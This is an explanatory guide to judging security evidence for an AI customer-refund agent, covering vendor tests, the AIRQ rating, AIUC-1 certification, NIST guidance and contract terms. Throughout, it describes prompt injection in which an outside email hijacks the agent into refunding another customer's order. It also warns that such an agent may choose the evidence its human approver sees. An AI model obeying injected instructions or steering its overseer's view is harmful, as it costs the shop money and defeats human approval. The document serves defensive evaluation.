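A report with no failures may be honest, but the attacks may have been too weak to work on any agent. The vendor can rule that out by running the same attacks on a version of the agent without its defences and showing that some succeed.

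Vendors have good reason not to publish working attacks, since criminals could use them. The shop can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement or to read the report on the vendor's screen. If the vendor still refuses, the shop should treat the 99.2% figure as unsupported.

### Ranking the evidence

The shop mainly wants to know whether a stranger's email can make the agent refund someone else's order. A vendor's statement that the agent is "protected against prompt injection" is the weakest evidence. It is a little more useful in a contract, because the shop might be entitled to compensation if the statement is false.

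A vendor's own test is better because it gives the shop results it can question. But the vendor chose which attacks to run and which results to show.

An independent test removes some of that control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes assessors who check how a developer ran its tests from those who apply their own methods. The shop should find out which kind assessed the product, because an assessor who only checks the vendor's procedure may miss attacks the vendor never considered. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* recommends verifying assessors' qualifications and independence, and repeating assessments at least once a year and after significant changes.

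A buyer gets the strongest evidence by testing its own configuration, because that test covers the credentials and data that a vendor's test can't include. The buyer needs a test account and, if the product runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor's written permission to attack it.

This order assumes that everyone tested with equal care. A vendor's 2,500 varied attempts give a better estimate of how often the model follows injected instructions than the shop's 20 test emails. The shop can rely on the vendor's figure and use its own day of testing to check what happens after the model follows one.

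### The AI Risk Quadrant

For well-known products, a buyer may find that someone has already published a rating. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, scored 100 agents in ten classes, using public evidence. The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) gives each agent a score for attack surface, meaning how easily someone could compromise it, and another for its defences. A third score covers blast radius. The first two scores place the agent in one of four groups:

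| Group | Attack surface (1–10) | Defences (0–15) | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified Leaders | 5 or more | 7 or more | 11% |
| Tight Operators | Below 5 | 7 or more | 33% |
| Exposed Giants | 5 or more | Below 7 | 40% |
| Humble Providers | Below 5 | Below 7 | 16% |

The headline finding is that only 11% of agents are both capable and well defended, but 44% of all agents reached the mark for defences. Three-quarters of that 44% miss the top group only because their attack surface is small, which most buyers would welcome.

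AIRQ treats a large attack surface as a sign of capability, so finding a flaw in an agent can improve its classification. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, published vulnerabilities raise the attack-surface score, and one serious flaw in how an agent handles outside data can add about 0.56 points. That could raise a well-defended agent's score from 4.8 to nearly 5.4 and move it into the Fortified Leaders group.

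The seven-point threshold for defences is also low. AIRQ awards up to three points each for input filtering, isolation, control of actions, output filtering and monitoring. An agent can reach seven with three points for monitoring, two for isolation, two for control of actions and none for input or output filtering.

AIRQ also combines attack surface (A), blast radius (B) and defences (D) into an overall score:

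B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

When D is 7, the formula reduces to B. An agent with a blast radius of 8 then scores 8 overall, which AIRQ labels "minimal risk", while an agent with a blast radius of 3 scores 3, or "high risk". If the shop narrowed its refund agent's access and left the defences unchanged, the rating would get worse. The score works this way by design, to reward capability that has matching defences. A buyer who wants to know how much damage an agent could do should read the three components instead of the overall score.

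### What the 83% means

Neelou and colleagues also report that 83% of claimed defences have no public evidence behind them. Neelou explained in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* that independent verification means evidence from public sources, as opposed to confidential vendor documents. Adversa AI's press release *AIRQ* (2026) goes further, stating that 83% of vendors' security claims "cannot be independently verified". A customer who has signed a confidentiality agreement might be able to verify many of these claims.

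A vendor may have an excellent sandbox but keep its design private, so a lack of public evidence doesn't prove that a control is missing. AIRQ's rules let detailed vendor documentation earn two points per area, but another passage allows only one point per area for closed-source agents whose controls are strong but can't be verified. Under the stricter rule, such an agent could score at most 5 out of 15, so it would fail the defence mark however good its controls were. AIRQ also scores only default settings, so it gives no credit for a limit that the customer sets in its own payment service.

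An agent can also look safer than it is because few researchers have examined it, so it receives few penalties for known flaws. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to read a clean record as "unexamined, not safe". AIRQ left out agents with too little public security evidence to score, so the 100 agents it scored aren't a random sample of the market.

A buyer can sensibly give no credit for a control that the vendor has not proven, since the buyer can ask for proof. But this rule is a poor way to estimate how many agents lack the control.

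The AIRQ scores are based on public documents, not on attacks against the agents. A series of AI programs collected the documents, built a profile of each agent and calculated the scores. Other programs checked the results, and people reviewed anything flagged and approved the final list. Adversa AI acknowledges that two raters could score the same agent differently.

All three lead authors are affiliated with Adversa AI, which sells attack testing and live protection for agents. They describe the project as independent and vendor-neutral, and they advise buyers to demand results from red-team testing, which their company sells. The contributors include people from NIST, Cisco and CrowdStrike, though the last two also sell security products. Buyers can use the published formulas to recalculate a score, but Adversa AI still has an interest in agents looking insecure.

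AIRQ is most useful to the shop as a source of questions. Neelou and colleagues recommend scoring a product twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer configures it. They place customer-support agents in a class with fairly strong approval controls and weak output filtering, and warn that such an agent may choose the evidence its human approver sees. The shop should therefore ask what checks a reply before it is sent, and which program fills in the approval screen.

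### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is a private standard for agents that AIUC launched in 2025. Its July 2026 release has three requirements that bear directly on attack testing:

| Requirement | Who tests | What they test | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| C002 | The vendor | The system, across its main risks, with a sign-off | Before deployment, for changes that need formal approval |
| B001 | A third party | Prompt injection, malicious tool calls and attempts to talk the model out of its rules | At least quarterly |
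| D004 | A third party | Whether tool calls can take unauthorised actions or reach restricted data | At least every three months |

None of these requirements sets a pass mark, so the shop can't learn from a certificate how often attacks succeed. A vendor could also change its model the day after a quarterly test, and almost three months might pass before an outsider attacked the new version. Until then, the shop would depend on the vendor's own pre-deployment test.

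AIUC runs the technical tests, and accredited auditors assess the rest of the evidence. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says AIUC also helps clients close gaps before it tests them. BSI also offers the certification (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, certifies them and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Vendors choose the auditor and which agent to certify. Zeltser compares this with companies paying the agencies that rated their debt, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears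 itself.

An AIUC-1 certificate is still better evidence than a vendor's statement, because someone outside the vendor has tested the agent by attacking it. The shop should ask which tools, model version and data flows the audit covered, and request the latest quarterly results. It shouldn't expect the certificate to cover the shop's own set-up. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certificates don't show whether a customer has configured an agent properly.

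Older certificates cover even less of this. SOC 2, a common audit of service companies, covers the vendor's general controls but not the risks specific to agents. Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between vendors' compliance certificates and their agents' defences when they excluded monitoring.

### What NIST has produced

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. It is also writing "overlays", which select and adapt those controls for particular uses of AI. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for uses including single agents and groups of agents, ExecutiveGov reported. The detailed outline that followed in January (NIST, 2026) is for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications, and does not cover agents. At that point, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI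 Systems* (2025) listed no finished overlay. If a vendor claims to follow a NIST overlay for agents, the shop should ask what its document number is and whether it is a draft.

NIST published more documents about agents in autumn 2026, but a search for "AI agent" may miss some of them because NIST now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order in September. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes ten principles published on 27 October. They include giving each agent its own identity, keeping its access temporary and recording its actions in a log it can't alter. NIST concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and it hasn't yet published its detailed practice guide. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and remedies for those attacks, open for comment until 18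 December.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed under this definition. The definition would therefore not cover a refund agent hijacked by an email, so the shop would need a broader one in its contract. NIST plans separate guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

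In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company, but the concern is relevant to any buyer of a hosted agent. The vendor holds the prompts and tool calls, while the shop has only its payment and mail records. After a bad refund, the shop could see where the money went but not which email caused the refund, unless its contract gives it access to the vendor's logs.

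### Legal duties to test or audit

The EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in both articles. A buyer should therefore ask what level of security the vendor considered "appropriate" and how it measured that level.

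The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An agent that pays small refunds is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that decides which customers get credit might.

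Starting in 2028, Illinois SB 315 requires audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The law doesn't cover most company agents, because a shop or vendor that rents a model is not a large frontier developer.

Most buyers will therefore have to write their right to evidence into the contract. The shop using the refund agent could ask for a test report with every major version, 30 days' notice of a model change, access to the logs of its own tickets, and permission to attack a test account.
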